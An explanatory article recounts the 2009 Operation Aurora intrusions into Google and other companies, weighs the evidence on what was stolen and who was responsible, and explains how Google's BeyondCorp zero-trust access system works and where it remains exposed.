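# Operation Aurora, Google's shift to zero trust, and whether AI labs should build new secure environments

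## What happened to Google and other companies in 2009?

Operation Aurora was a campaign of computer intrusions in the second half of 2009 against Google and at least twenty other large companies. The intruders, whom investigators traced to China, got into corporate networks through individual employees' computers. They copied valuable material, above all source code, the text that programmers write to create software. The security company McAfee named the campaign after the word "Aurora", which its researchers found in one of the intruders' files.

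Google publicly disclosed the attack on it on January 12, 2010. Over the following years, it rebuilt how its employees reach internal systems, in a project called BeyondCorp, so that being on the company's network no longer gave a user any extra access. In this approach, known as zero trust, systems grant or deny each request based on the user, the device and the resource. Companies that train advanced AI models now have to defend against the same kind of intruder, and must decide whether to improve their existing systems or build new ones that reuse nothing from the old.

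### The perimeter model and its weak point

In 2009 most large companies relied on the perimeter model, which meant they guarded the edge of their network and largely trusted whatever was inside it. Firewalls at the edge blocked unwanted traffic from the internet. Employees could open internal websites, shared files and program code mainly because their computers were on the company network. Those working from home or on the road joined that network through an encrypted connection called a virtual private network (VPN).

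The perimeter model fails once an outsider controls a single machine inside the network. An intruder can gain that control through a zero-day flaw, a defect that the software's maker has not yet fixed, which leaves even a fully updated computer open to attack. The intruder can then install a backdoor, a hidden route into the machine that skips the normal login. A backdoor is one kind of foothold, meaning any means by which an intruder can return. A stolen password or a few lines of altered code can also serve as a foothold. From the first machine, the intruder moves to others on the same network, a step called lateral movement, which the perimeter model does little to prevent.

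Firewalls did little to stop Aurora because the connection started inside the victim's network. George Kurtz, then McAfee's chief technology officer, investigated the intrusions for several victims and told The Washington Times (2010) that the intruders never broke through a firewall. An employee's computer connected to their server, and they controlled the computer over that connection.

### From a chat message to Google's source code

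The intruders prepared for months. According to The Washington Times, they collected details about people with high-level access to company data, partly from Facebook, LinkedIn and other social networks, and then emailed or messaged them while posing as people the targets knew. They infected few machines. Kurtz said they targeted engineers and quality-assurance developers, whose accounts had broad access.

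The attackers got into Google through its Beijing office. Staff there used an outside Microsoft messaging service to chat with colleagues, partners and clients, and several of them clicked a link sent with the same three-word taunt. This account comes from the cybersecurity reporter Nicole Perlroth, who interviewed the Google security staff who handled the case. Literary Hub published the excerpt from her 2021 book. In 2010, The New York Times had described a single employee and a single message, but the difference is small because one click was enough to let the attackers in.

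The link opened a website hosted in Taiwan, where a script exploited a zero-day flaw in Internet Explorer. According to McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"*, a user only had to load the page on a vulnerable Windows computer. The script then corrupted the browser's memory and made the computer download and run a program that installed a remote access Trojan. This malware started up with the computer, contacted an outside server and let whoever ran the server view, create and change information on the machine. A Windows safeguard called Data Execution Prevention would have stopped the only version of the attack known at the time. It was on by default in Internet Explorer 8 but only optional in version 7, which suggests that at least some victims were using old browsers. Microsoft had known about the flaw since September 2009 and released a fix on January 21, 2010.

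The intruders tried to avoid detection. *Google Hack Attack Was Ultra Sophisticated, New Details Show* (Zetter, 2010) reported McAfee's finding that they had combined encryption and stealth programming with the previously unknown browser flaw. The malware disguised its traffic to control servers in Illinois, Texas and Taiwan as SSL, the protocol that protects ordinary secure web pages, so to anyone watching the network the traffic would have looked like an employee visiting a secure site.

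The intruders moved from the infected computer in China to the computers of a critical group of software developers at Google's headquarters in California, then gained control of the repository the developers used, according to a New York Times account relayed in *Insider reveals details of Google hacks* (Neal, 2010). A repository is a shared store that holds a company's source code and the history of every change to it. The intruders also had access to Moma, an internal directory that described each Google employee's work, and may have used it to pick out particular people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the Times's reporting, *Hackers stole Google password program*. They also seem to have researched the developers in detail beforehand.

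They then copied the code to machines at Rackspace, a web-hosting company in Texas, some of which they ran through stolen customer accounts. Traffic from Google to a large American host would have attracted little notice. The Times could not establish whether they then moved the code elsewhere, though they probably did.

### What other victims had in common

These accounts of Google's case do not explain how the intruders used passwords and permissions to get from Beijing to the developers in California. The fullest description of how they did this comes from the consultancy iSEC Partners, which investigated the intrusions with several victims. In *"Aurora" Response Recommendations*, its partner Alex Stamos (2010) described a sequence that recurred across companies. He did not name his clients, so his account suggests how the intruders moved through Google but does not prove it.

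By his account, the intruders first tricked an employee, often in an overseas office, into visiting a malicious site that infected the employee's machine. They then used passwords stored on that machine, or a local administrator account, to gain more control over the company's Windows network. Their target was Active Directory, the Microsoft system that holds the accounts and scrambled passwords of everyone on such a network. They left software on an infected machine that waited for a domain administrator, someone with control over the whole Windows network, to log in for maintenance. The software captured the scrambled form of that administrator's password. The intruders could use it to copy the entire password database and crack the passwords on their own computers, where the company couldn't see them.

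The cracked passwords gave the intruders VPN access, and where they lacked a suitable account, they created a fake user on the VPN server. They then hardly needed their malware, because they could log in as a traveling employee would, and Stamos found that they preferred to. Removing the malware from every infected computer at this stage would still have left them with working passwords. At some companies they went on to steal source code or intellectual property from internal websites, while at others they moved into the systems that served customers.

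Some companies were first infected through software other than Internet Explorer. Stamos also listed flaws in Adobe Acrobat, and *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* (Helft and Markoff, 2010) reported that some researchers suspected booby-trapped PDF documents in the first days after Google's announcement. Adobe happened to release a fix for a serious flaw in its PDF software on the day of the announcement. Perlroth and the New York Times both described the attack on Google as starting with a web link.

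Every victim that iSEC worked with had company-wide antivirus software, but it didn't prevent the first infection or the subsequent spread at any of them. Stamos also wrote that none of the techniques was particularly novel, and that the intruders stood out for their skill, patience and tenacity. McAfee and Google, by contrast, described the attack as unprecedented in its sophistication, and both had some reason to stress how formidable the enemy was. The two views are easier to reconcile if one separates the stages of the attack. Zero-day flaws and carefully disguised malware were rarely used against commercial companies in 2009. Once inside, the intruders relied on shared administrator passwords and overly generous permissions, which most companies had.

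### Why the repositories lay open

On March 3, 2010, McAfee released a paper on the systems companies use to store and manage source code, which helped explain why Aurora had worked so well. Kurtz said, as quoted in CRN's *RSA: Aurora Hackers Targeted Google Source Code*, that companies guarded their financial systems closely but left the repositories holding their intellectual property broadly accessible to anyone who got past the perimeter. He told CIO, a trade magazine, that source code systems give an intruder several ways in because they are designed to let people around the world work on the same code, and that few companies protected or monitored them well.

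McAfee's researchers examined one such product, Perforce, which Google used. They found that it sent passwords across the network without encryption, let anonymous users create accounts, and ran with more privileges on its host machine than it needed. CRN reported that these bugs had let the intruders reach source code easily. Its maker replied (Perforce, 2010) that the intruders had posed as legitimate users, that McAfee had tested a free trial version that ships with its security switched off, and that McAfee had not determined that the flaws played any part in the attacks. Stamos, who had no product to defend, similarly told CIO that the intruders controlled engineers' computers, which already had permission to open the code.

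If Stamos is right, a better-built repository would not have helped much, because each engineer could see too much. CIO quoted him as saying, "Most engineer have access to way more than they need." At Google, according to a paper by one of its employees, 8,000 engineers had access to a Perforce server that held about 600 gigabytes of data. With access that broad, an intruder might reach the valuable code through any of several thousand engineers' machines, rather than having to find the one guarded machine that stores it.

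Engineers who can read a repository can often write to it too, and so could anyone using their accounts. *Source Code Likely Lifted in Google Attacks* (Mark, 2010) reports Kurtz's statement that the intruders had the opportunity to change source code without the companies' knowledge, although investigators had found no evidence that they did. An alteration can be harder to identify than a theft, and it can give intruders a foothold that remains after every computer they touched is replaced, because the company builds the altered code into its own products and installs it on clean machines. In March 2010, The Washington Times reported a similar fear among specialists, that the campaign had left undetectable software on American company networks for later use.

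The lack of evidence that the attackers altered source code is somewhat reassuring, since many skilled people were looking. But Kurtz had also complained that companies did little logging around their source code, which would make suspicious changes hard to find. Google reported stolen intellectual property and did not mention altered code.

### What the intruders took from Google

The firmest evidence is Google's own statement, *A new approach to China* (2010), by its chief legal officer, David Drummond. He wrote that intellectual property had been stolen from Google in a highly sophisticated attack originating from China, but did not say what was taken. He added that a primary goal of the intruders had been to access the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that they had largely failed. They reached two accounts and saw only email subject lines and account details such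 as the date of creation. In the same investigation, Google found that outsiders had routinely entered the accounts of dozens of other activists in the United States, China and Europe. Drummond treated this as a separate matter, most likely caused by phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) or malware on the activists' computers. He also announced that Google would stop censoring its Chinese search results, and in March 2010 the company moved that service to Hong Kong.

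In April 2010 the New York Times reported that the intruders had stolen source code for Gaia, the program that let users and employees reach email and Google's other services by signing in once with one password. The theft took two days. The intruders do not seem to have taken users' passwords, but the code would have let them search Google's login system for weaknesses, perhaps including some that Google had not found. The Times relied on one person with direct knowledge of the investigation, according to The Independent's *Google cyberattack 'hit password system'*. Google declined to comment on the Times's story. The Wall Street Journal's *Google Attackers Gained Access to Computer Code* (Worthen and Vascellaro, 2010) cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said that the intruders had reached the code that authenticates users and the repository that contained it. Both papers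 may have spoken to the same person, so the second report is weaker confirmation than it appears.

Better support for the Times's story came fourteen years later from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that interviewed Google while investigating a different intrusion. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) says the group thought to be behind Aurora sought out the location of account login code and the specific engineers who wrote it. The group also wanted to know how companies manage the cryptographic keys behind login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. The board was describing the group's general habits and did not state that Gaia's code left Google. Still, its description, which it credited to Google, closely matches the Times's story, including the search for individual developers. It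 seems reasonable to accept that the intruders reached the login code, and to be a little less sure how much of it they took.

There is weaker evidence that the intruders also read records of American surveillance. In May 2013 the Washington Post reported that they had entered a database with years of information about court orders authorizing surveillance of Gmail users (story also carried by The Japan Times, 2013). They were apparently trying to learn which Chinese intelligence operatives in the United States were being watched. The Post's sources were unnamed current and former government officials, and it was unclear how much the intruders had learned. *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation* (Schwartz, 2013) quotes one former official who said such knowledge is useful because people who know they are under investigation can destroy information and get colleagues out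 of the country. The same official warned that the operation might equally have been a ruse to feed American agencies false information.

Most of the other statements that seem to support the Post's account are weak evidence for it. David Aucsmith, a senior director at Microsoft, told a conference in April 2013 that intruders had also looked for accounts under wiretap orders at his company. He soon retracted the claim, explaining that he had been repeating what he had read about Aurora and was not citing any Microsoft finding, as iTnews reports in *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring*. The security writer Bruce Schneier stated as fact in January 2010 that the intruders got in through a system Google built to comply with search warrants. By February he was calling this an unconfirmed rumor, and a reader criticized him for the change in the comments on *More Details on the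 Chinese Attack Against Google* (Schneier, 2010).

One early report gives the claim some independent support. On January 13, 2010, the day after Google's announcement, SiliconANGLE (2010) quoted a Computerworld story in which an unnamed source described the alarm inside Google just before Christmas, when staff realized that the malware was reaching the company's internal intercept systems. Together with the anonymous officials who spoke to the Post more than three years later, this source makes the claim plausible. Google has not confirmed it, and declined to comment in 2013.

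### How many companies, and how Google found out

Google counted at least twenty other victims, in internet services, finance, technology, media and chemicals. Independent researchers soon counted at least 34 companies, according to Helft and Markoff, and later articles tend to repeat this figure. Stamos wrote in February 2010 that Google had notified more than 30 companies and that over a hundred may have been targets, though he found it hard to tell how closely the intruders in those cases were related to the ones who attacked Google. Kurtz gave a range of 30 to 100.

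These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Google was giving a minimum while it was still notifying companies, and the higher figures combine firms that lost data with firms that intruders only tried to breach or that a related group attacked with similar tools. Hardly any victims wanted to be counted. Adobe said it had learned of an incident on January 2, 2010 (Krebs on Security, 2010), but it did not know whether the incident was related to Google's. Akamai, Juniper Networks and Rackspace acknowledged that they had been targets. Press reports also named Yahoo, Symantec, Northrop Grumman, Morgan Stanley and Dow Chemical. A person familiar with Yahoo's position told Helft and Markoff that the company did not believe it had suffered the same attack.

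There are also two accounts of how the attack was discovered. In Perlroth's, excerpted in Literary Hub, an intern on Google's security team noticed an alarm on a Monday afternoon in mid-December 2009. Google had just installed new alarms across its network, and they went off so often that he assumed another intern had gone somewhere on the network he shouldn't have. Over dinner, his colleagues wondered whether an insider was looking for salary records. They realized that somebody had broken in only as the activity spread from computer to computer and an engineer in Zurich took over tracking it overnight. Heather Adkins, who ran the information security team, called it the fastest attack they had ever seen.

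The Washington Times reported instead that Google eventually learned of the attack from a Chinese human rights activist in New York, who warned the company that someone in Taiwan was also using his email account.

Perlroth's version is better supported. Her sources are named and witnessed the events, and her date agrees with Google's statement, whereas the newspaper did not say who had told it about the activist. Google also said the break-ins to activists' accounts were separate from the intrusion into its network. The activist may well have complained, and a reporter may have conflated two simultaneous investigations. The only activist named, Tenzin Seldon, received a warning rather than giving one. In early January 2010, Stanford officials told Seldon, a 20-year-old student and Tibetan activist, to contact Google because someone had entered her Gmail account. Helft and Markoff reported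 that Google examined her laptop and found no malware on it.

None of these accounts establishes the day the intruders first got into Google. The wider campaign began around the middle of 2009. In December, the security team thought it was watching the early stages of reconnaissance, and the Times's source said the login code was stolen within two days. But the tripwires were new and could not have detected anything before they were installed, so the intruders could have been inside for an afternoon or for months.

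### Who did it

Google said from the start that the attack came from China, but declined to say whether the Chinese government was involved. By 2022, Google was calling Aurora a nation-state attack, in *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*, its announcement of a documentary series. The Chinese government denied any involvement, and Chinese state media presented Google's accusation as a US government strategy. Investigators traced some of the activity to two Chinese schools, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Lanxiang Vocational School, which also denied involvement.

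The public technical evidence suggests a link to China, but it is thin. An analysis published on the website of the security company Sophos found an unusual error-checking routine in the malware. The routine's source code had appeared in a Chinese-language paper and, as far as the analyst could find, almost nowhere outside Chinese websites. This suggests that the programmer could read Chinese, but it doesn't show who was paying for the work. The security firm HBGary used the same routine and domain registrations to trace the owner of a small Chinese company whose internet service many of the attacks had used. It found no sign that he had taken part, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Aurora malware investigated*. Experienced intruders also route their attacks through other countries to mislead investigators, as Helft and Markoff pointed out at the time.

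American officials made claims that went beyond the technical evidence, mostly without offering public proof. One told The Washington Times that the government could link the attack to Chinese government organs "with some confidence", but would not explain how, to avoid making future attacks harder to trace. A diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks published in late 2010 reported a single source's claim to the US embassy in Beijing that the operation was part of a coordinated campaign by government operatives, private security experts and recruited outlaws. *Cyber Command was worried that WikiLeaks dump would burn Operation Aurora intel* (Vavra, 2020) describes a Cyber Command report from the same period that raised concerns that the leaked cables would show adversaries how much the US government knew about their tools and servers. The released text is heavily redacted and does not name Aurora or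 China.

Researchers have given the group several names. Symantec, a security company that helped Google investigate, called the people behind Aurora the Elderwood group. In 2013 it wrote that a second group, Hidden Lynx, may have been involved, but it did not accuse the Chinese government, according to Insurance Journal's *Hacker Group in China Linked to Cyberattacks Against U.S. Firms* (2013). Perlroth identifies the intruders as a government contract group that the US National Security Agency tracked as Legion Yankee. These labels may well overlap, because each organization names only the activity it can see. The investigators largely agree on the country involved, and disagree mostly about which team did the work and how directly a ministry gave the orders.

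Google's analysts told the Cyber Safety Review Board that they could connect the group responsible for Aurora with at least one entity tied to Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a Chinese espionage group active since about 2000. In 2023 Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in, and used those tokens to read the email of senior American officials, including the Secretary of Commerce. Nine months after discovering that intrusion, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

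## How does BeyondCorp decide who gets access?

Google began building BeyondCorp after Aurora, but the reasoning behind it was already several years old.

### From the Jericho Forum to "zero trust"

In the early 2000s the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security professionals, began to argue that companies should stop relying on the edge of the network for protection. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) recounts that firewalls were getting harder to maintain as traffic grew in volume and variety, and that the networks behind them were vulnerable. The Forum set out its alternative in eleven "commandments". In the May 2007 version, it accepted that firewalls might still give basic protection, but argued that individual systems and data would have to protect themselves, because protection is easier when it is closer to the asset. Every device had to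 be able to keep to its security rules on an untrusted network, including the open internet.

The Forum closed in October 2013. Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced that its work was done and that the end of the perimeter was an established fact. Security specialists may have believed this, but company networks had hardly changed. A year later, Ward and Beyer (2014) wrote in *BeyondCorp*, Google's first paper on its new system, that virtually every company still used firewalls to enforce perimeter security.

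ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025) says the term "zero trust" is generally accepted as originating in a September 2010 report by John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester. The report came out eight months after Google disclosed the attack. In *No More Chewy Centers* (2010), Kindervag compared the usual corporate network to an M&M, hard on the outside and soft in the middle. His main example was an insider with working passwords, against whom a firewall is little help. Philip Cummings worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus, and he sold consumers' credit reports to a criminal gang. He left the job in 2000, but he had set up a laptop that let his partners download the reports automatically, and the theft of some 30,000 identities went on until 2002.

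Kindervag proposed treating all network traffic as untrusted instead of dividing networks into trusted and untrusted ones. He said companies should secure access to every resource wherever the request comes from, give people only the access their jobs require, and inspect and log everything. He also warned that a network cannot really establish who is using it, because it carries only packets of data, and the information in them about their origin may be false.

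*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of zero trust. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in August 2020 as Special Publication 800-207. It defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate decisions about each access request, with the least privilege the task needs, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". It emphasizes that zero trust is a set of principles, not a single architecture. In its general model, a policy engine decides whether to allow a request, a policy administrator opens or closes the connection, and a policy enforcement point in the connection's path carries out the decision.

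NIST adds detail to the definition with seven tenets. A company should treat all its data sources and computing services as resources to protect, and secure all communication, whatever network it uses. Access to one resource should not give access to another. Policy should consider the current state of the user and the device, so the company has to monitor its devices and keep collecting information about them. NIST concedes that few organizations will meet every tenet in its purest form. It is also a little inconsistent about whether to check access for each request, as in the definition, or for each session, as in the tenets.

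### BeyondCorp's three principles

According to Google's *A new approach to enterprise security*, access depends on what Google knows about the user and the device. Its first principle is that the network a person connects from must not determine which services they can reach. All access must also be encrypted, authenticated to establish who or what is making the request, and authorized to establish whether that person or machine may have what they want. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) applies these requirements to every request, not only the one that opens a session.

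These principles let Google remove the need for a privileged internal network and move its corporate applications to the internet, as Ward and Beyer describe. That move would have looked reckless in 2009. Anyone in the world can send a request to one of these applications, but the request reaches it only after passing the checks.

### Knowing the device

To judge a device, Google has to know that it exists and what condition it is in. It keeps this information in the Device Inventory Service, which continually collects reports about the company's computers and phones. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (McDonald and Harl, 2019) puts the fleet at several hundred thousand devices. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest account of the service, which by then had taken in billions of changes from more than 15 sources, typically about three million a day, for a total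 of over 80 terabytes. Google keeps the old records so that investigators can reconstruct a machine's history after an incident.

Software gathers some of the data automatically. These "observed" data include the operating system version, the installed programs, and the date and result of the last security scan. IT staff enter "prescribed" data by hand, such as the device's assigned owner and the people allowed to use it. Google compares the records to confirm that a machine belongs to the company and to find sources that contradict each other.

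Matching these records to the right machine is hard because the sources use different identifiers. The asset system may identify a laptop by its serial number, while the system that stores disk-encryption keys records only the hard drive's serial number. The certificate issuer has a certificate's fingerprint, and the network equipment has a network card's hardware address. The inventory can merge these four records into one only after a program on the laptop reports several of the identifiers together.

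Repairs and typing errors complicate this further. When a technician moves a hard drive from one laptop to another or replaces a motherboard, the machine may no longer match its record. McDonald and Harl found that even serial numbers sometimes appear twice, and that the number printed on a box can differ from the one stored in the device. Google audited the whole fleet before relying on the data, and now refuses to install an operating system on a new machine until its inventory record is correct. According to Osborn and colleagues, simple matching rules handle most cases, but getting close to 100% takes an extremely complex set of rules. They thought the effort necessary because a tiny fraction of bad records could lock hundreds or thousands of employees out of their work.

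Google also gives each laptop and desktop a certificate, a file signed by the company's certificate authority and paired with a secret number called a private key. When the computer opens an encrypted connection, it proves that it holds the key without revealing it. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) says that nobody can copy or fake this identity if the key is stored in secure hardware such as a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built to keep keys from leaving the machine. Phones used a different identifier from the phone's operating system.

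The inventory uses the certificate as a device's main identifier. If a laptop's certificate changes, the inventory treats it as a different device, even when every other identifier stays the same. If the same certificate appears on a second machine, the mismatch with the other identifiers lowers the trust tier.

### From identity to trust tier

A valid certificate proves which device is connecting, but not that the device is safe. Google learned to check the two separately. At first it issued certificates only to trusted devices, so a certificate was enough to show that a device was trusted. Google (2019) describes the problems with this approach. If certificates lasted a year, a new security requirement could take a year to reach every machine. Renewing them daily or monthly would have burdened users and support staff. And if a laptop fell slightly out of date, Google could only respond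 by revoking its certificate, which cut off all access.

A separate program, the Trust Inferer, reads the inventory and assigns each device a trust tier. Security and systems engineers write its rules. One rule for basic access requires the device to run an approved version of its operating system. Highly privileged access has further requirements, such as an encrypted disk and the latest security patches. In 2016 the program checked dozens of fields about each device, and one possible requirement for high trust was that the data from all sources match. The program reassesses a device whenever new data arrive or the device stops reporting.

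Each resource has a minimum tier. Google first used four tiers, so that the owner of an application could open its less sensitive parts to less trusted devices. Security engineers liked this, but employees could not work out which tier they needed, so Google cut the number to three: Untrusted, Basic Access and Highly-Privileged Access. Employees choose between more access and more freedom to configure their own machines. Higher trust also brings more interruptions, because credentials expire sooner and the system checks more often that the user is present.

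The Trust Inferer does most of its work before anyone makes a request. It sends its results to the servers that enforce access, usually in less than a second, although data that Google has to collect by periodic polling can take several minutes. When researchers found Stagefright, a flaw in Android phones, this let Google bar potentially affected devices before they next requested access, even if they were not connected at the time.

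### Knowing the user

BeyondCorp gets its information about people from a database of users and groups. Google says in *Preparing for a BeyondCorp world at your company* that it had to restructure its job categories to reflect what people actually did, and then ask who needed to see source code, internal bug reports or customer records. This administrative work was tedious, but it addresses Stamos's complaint that engineers had overly broad access, which no check on their laptops would have fixed.

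Employees prove who they are through single sign-on, a central login service for many applications. Twingate's *Google BeyondCorp*, a summary by a company that sells a competing product, says that the service issues short-lived tokens that define the user's current role. A token is data that the browser sends with later requests so that the user doesn't have to type a password each time. Its short life limits how long a thief could use it.

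### Where the decision happens

The access proxy receives all requests to internal applications. Google built it by extending the servers that already handled web traffic for its applications. The proxy identifies the device from its certificate and the user through single sign-on, then queries the Access Control Engine, which returns a decision to allow or deny the request.

The engine applies a written policy. Cittadini and colleagues describe global rules, which apply to every service, and rules for particular services. A global rule, for example, bars devices at a low tier from submitting source code, while a service's own rule might admit a certain group of outside vendors to one web application. The engine checks the rules in order and applies the first that matches, as a firewall does. Because every gateway uses the same engine, Google can change the policy everywhere at once. When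 Google learned of a zero-day flaw in plugins bundled with its Chrome browser, it added a rule that sent anyone with an outdated version to a page of update instructions. The rule was in force across the company within 30 minutes.

If the request is approved, the proxy removes the user's login credential, so that the application cannot reuse it, and forwards the rest over an encrypted connection. The proxy and the application verify each other's identity. The proxy can also send the device's trust tier, and the application may show less detail to a less trusted device. The application makes finer decisions, such as whether one person may edit another's document. The proxy logs the request, with the user, the device and the information needed to reconstruct the access decision.

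Some tools do not use ordinary web traffic. For example, programmers often control remote machines through SSH, an encrypted command-line connection. Google wraps SSH traffic in web requests so that the proxy can apply the same rules. SSH servers and the office network can also act as gateways.

A laptop connected at the office presents the same certificate as it does in a café. A network server looks up the Trust Inferer's assignment and places the laptop on a segment of the network. A device that is no longer trusted goes to a quarantine segment with little on it. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) calls the normal segment the Managed Non-Privileged network. According to Twingate, it connects only to the internet, so employees in the office reach internal applications through the access proxy, as they would from anywhere else. Google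 allowed some exceptions that lasted for years.

### One request, three ways

The decision comes down to a rule:

BeyondCorp allows a request only if the user is authenticated and authorized for the resource, the device is in the inventory, and the device's tier is at least the minimum the resource requires.

Every condition must hold, so someone with the wrong job role is denied access even on a perfectly maintained laptop. The rule does not include the network a request comes from. Osborn and colleagues mention restricting connections from blocks of internet addresses known to be malicious, but no network counts in a request's favor. The rule also needs a few exceptions. Software that fetches security updates has no human user to authenticate, and a brand-new laptop has to download its operating system before Google can trust it. Google lets such a laptop reach the installation service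 because the inventory lists it as company property.

Suppose an engineer on café Wi-Fi opens an internal code-review tool, a website where programmers check each other's changes, and the tool requires Highly-Privileged Access.

1. Her browser connects to the access proxy over the internet. Her laptop presents its certificate and proves that it holds the private key.
2. She has not logged in yet, so she goes through single sign-on with her password and a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key. The login service gives her browser a token.
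3. The proxy passes the identities of the user and the device to the Access Control Engine. Her group may use the tool, the inventory lists her laptop, and the Trust Inferer has already placed it in the highest tier.
4. The engine approves the request. The proxy removes her credential, forwards the request to the tool and records what happened.
5. She clicks on a colleague's change, and the checks run again.

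She would go through the same checks at her desk. Software Engineering Daily's *Google BeyondCorp* (2018) similarly describes an engineer in a Starbucks and a human resources employee in the office going through the same proxy.

Now suppose her laptop lacks a security patch. If the patch is not critical, she probably has a grace period, during which a pop-up warns her that she is about to lose access. If she ignores it, the Trust Inferer moves the laptop down to Basic Access. Her password still works and she still has the right job, but she can no longer open the code-review tool. She can still open the cafeteria menu and other less sensitive pages. The page denying her access links to instructions for fixing the problem. Once she installs the patch, the laptop reports its new state and she gets her access back. If the missing patch is critical, the laptop may be limited to the services that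 repair it.

In the last case, an intruder has her password and types it into his own computer. The proxy accepts the connection without a valid certificate, but only to show him a readable refusal. The login page may stop him when it requires the second proof of identity. Even if he has tricked her into giving him that too, his request fails the access rule because the inventory has no record of his computer. Copying the certificate file from her laptop would not help him without the private key.

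The third case shows the biggest difference between BeyondCorp and the systems the Aurora intruders found. At the companies Stamos investigated, the intruders could log in with just cracked passwords, while BeyondCorp would have required them to keep control of a working company laptop.

### What "assume the internal network is hostile" means

Osborn and colleagues write that BeyondCorp considers internal and external networks completely untrusted. NIST similarly says that devices should always act as if an attacker is present on the company network, whether or not anyone has found one. BeyondCorp's proxy therefore encrypts traffic to applications even inside Google's buildings, and applications require proof that a request came from the proxy. An intruder who taps an office cable would see encrypted data, and one who plugs in a laptop would have roughly the same access as from a café.

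The assumption covers only the network. Google does not assume that attackers control all its laptops, login servers and databases, because then it would have no reliable basis for deciding who gets access. Rose and colleagues make a related point using the example of an airport, where passengers and staff mix freely in the boarding area because they have all been screened at the security checkpoint. They call such an area an implicit trust zone, and advise making it as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to what it protects. BeyondCorp shrinks the zone from the whole office network to whatever lies behind the proxy.

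### What Google must still trust

*BeyondCorp* (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that a security system is only as secure as the other systems it trusts. The paper calls Google's fleet of devices "the new perimeter". An intruder trying to defeat BeyondCorp would therefore try to corrupt the information it uses to decide who gets access, or look for a device that already passes its checks.

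The inventory is probably the most valuable target. If an intruder could add a machine to it with false records of its patches and owner, the Trust Inferer would treat the machine as legitimate, though the intruder would still need a user's login. The intruder would also have to falsify several data sources consistently to avoid contradictions, which offers some protection. But staff enter some of the data by hand, and a few privileged maintainers can restore the inventory to an earlier state after a disaster. Google needs this emergency route because a system failure could otherwise lock out the people trying to repair it, but it also makes the maintainers' accounts valuable to an intruder.

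Cittadini and colleagues argue that Google would not lose control even if someone stole the certificate authority's secret key. The thief could produce any number of valid certificates, but BeyondCorp would not trust a device using one until the inventory recognized the certificate. For the same reason, Google stopped publishing lists of revoked certificates. If it suspects that someone has stolen a laptop's key, it lowers the laptop's tier instead. The argument is convincing if the inventory is reliable. However, certificate authorities supply some of the inventory's data, so an intruder deep inside the issuer might also be able to add false records to it.

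A single wrong rule in the policy engine can affect the whole company. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator with access to the engine's settings could make unapproved changes or mistakes, and that a compromised policy administrator could let in devices that the policy should exclude. They recommend logging and auditing every change. At Google, separate teams write the security policy, run the inventory and operate the engine. Application owners can also write their own rules, because no central team could keep up. Google tests the rules, but Cittadini and colleagues admit that logic errors get past the tests. Google also sets alarms for sudden rises or falls in the number of trusted devices. Such an alarm would catch a rule that accidentally gives thousands of laptops trusted status, but it would be unlikely to detect an intruder who did this for one laptop.

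Even reading the policy would help an intruder, because it shows which accounts can open which resources. It would be a better guide to whom to target than Moma, the staff directory that the Aurora intruders could read. The access proxy and the login service are sensitive too. The proxy decrypts users' requests, and applications trust the device information it sends. Anyone who could forge login tokens, as Storm-0558 did at Microsoft, could pose as any employee, though at Google they would still need a device that passes the access checks.

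The device itself can still be compromised, which is how the Aurora intruders started. Much of the information about a laptop comes from programs running on it, and malware with enough control could disable them or make them report that nothing is wrong. King and colleagues want machines to report odd behavior before malware can interfere, and to prove cryptographically that nobody has altered their basic software. They also advise planning for some machines to be compromised anyway. NIST similarly notes that an intruder with both an employee's credentials and company-owned device may still be able to open whatever the employee can.

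Patching could not have protected the first victim because the Internet Explorer flaw had no fix in December 2009. A fully patched laptop would have met the patch requirement even while the intruders were using it. BeyondCorp would have limited them to what that employee could open from that laptop and logged each request they made. How much they could steal would then have depended on the employee's permissions, which were very broad for Google's engineers at the time.

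## Did Google build a new environment or convert the old one?

Google mostly converted its old environment. It designed a new internal network and new access rules, then moved its existing staff, computers and applications to them while everyone kept working. This took more than a decade. Removing the intruders was a separate job that began at once, and Google has published much less about it.

### The first weeks

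After its security team discovered a break-in in December 2009, Google called Mandiant, a Virginia company that investigates intrusions. According to Perlroth's account in Literary Hub, Mandiant's team arrived the next day and asked for anything that might contain traces of the attackers, including firewall logs, web logs, emails and chats. Google's investigators asked employees around the world why their computers had opened particular files, and soon ruled out an insider. The attackers may well have already planted backdoors, so cleaning the first infected machines would not have been enough.

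The investigation outgrew three conference rooms, moved into an empty building and came to involve some 250 employees. Google recruited people from intelligence agencies and competitors with immediate $100,000 signing bonuses. Cofounder Sergey Brin took a personal interest and visited regularly. According to the technology site Android Authority's description of Google's 2022 documentary series *Hacking Google*, the security team also pulled hard drives from computers all over the campus to examine them for evidence. This put the computers out of use for a while, but we can't infer from it how many machines Google later rebuilt or threw away.

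Android Authority also reports that the team eventually removed the attacker from the network. Google's written accounts give little detail about how. On January 12, 2010, the day Google disclosed the attack, the head of its business products told customers that the company was introducing additional security measures, but did not name them (Girouard, *Keeping your data safe*, 2010). *Recovery and Aftermath* (Perry, O'Connor and colleagues), a chapter of Google's 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, says that Google made some changes "overnight" after Aurora, but does not list them. It says other changes took longer, such as BeyondCorp and the wider use of hardware security keys for logging in.

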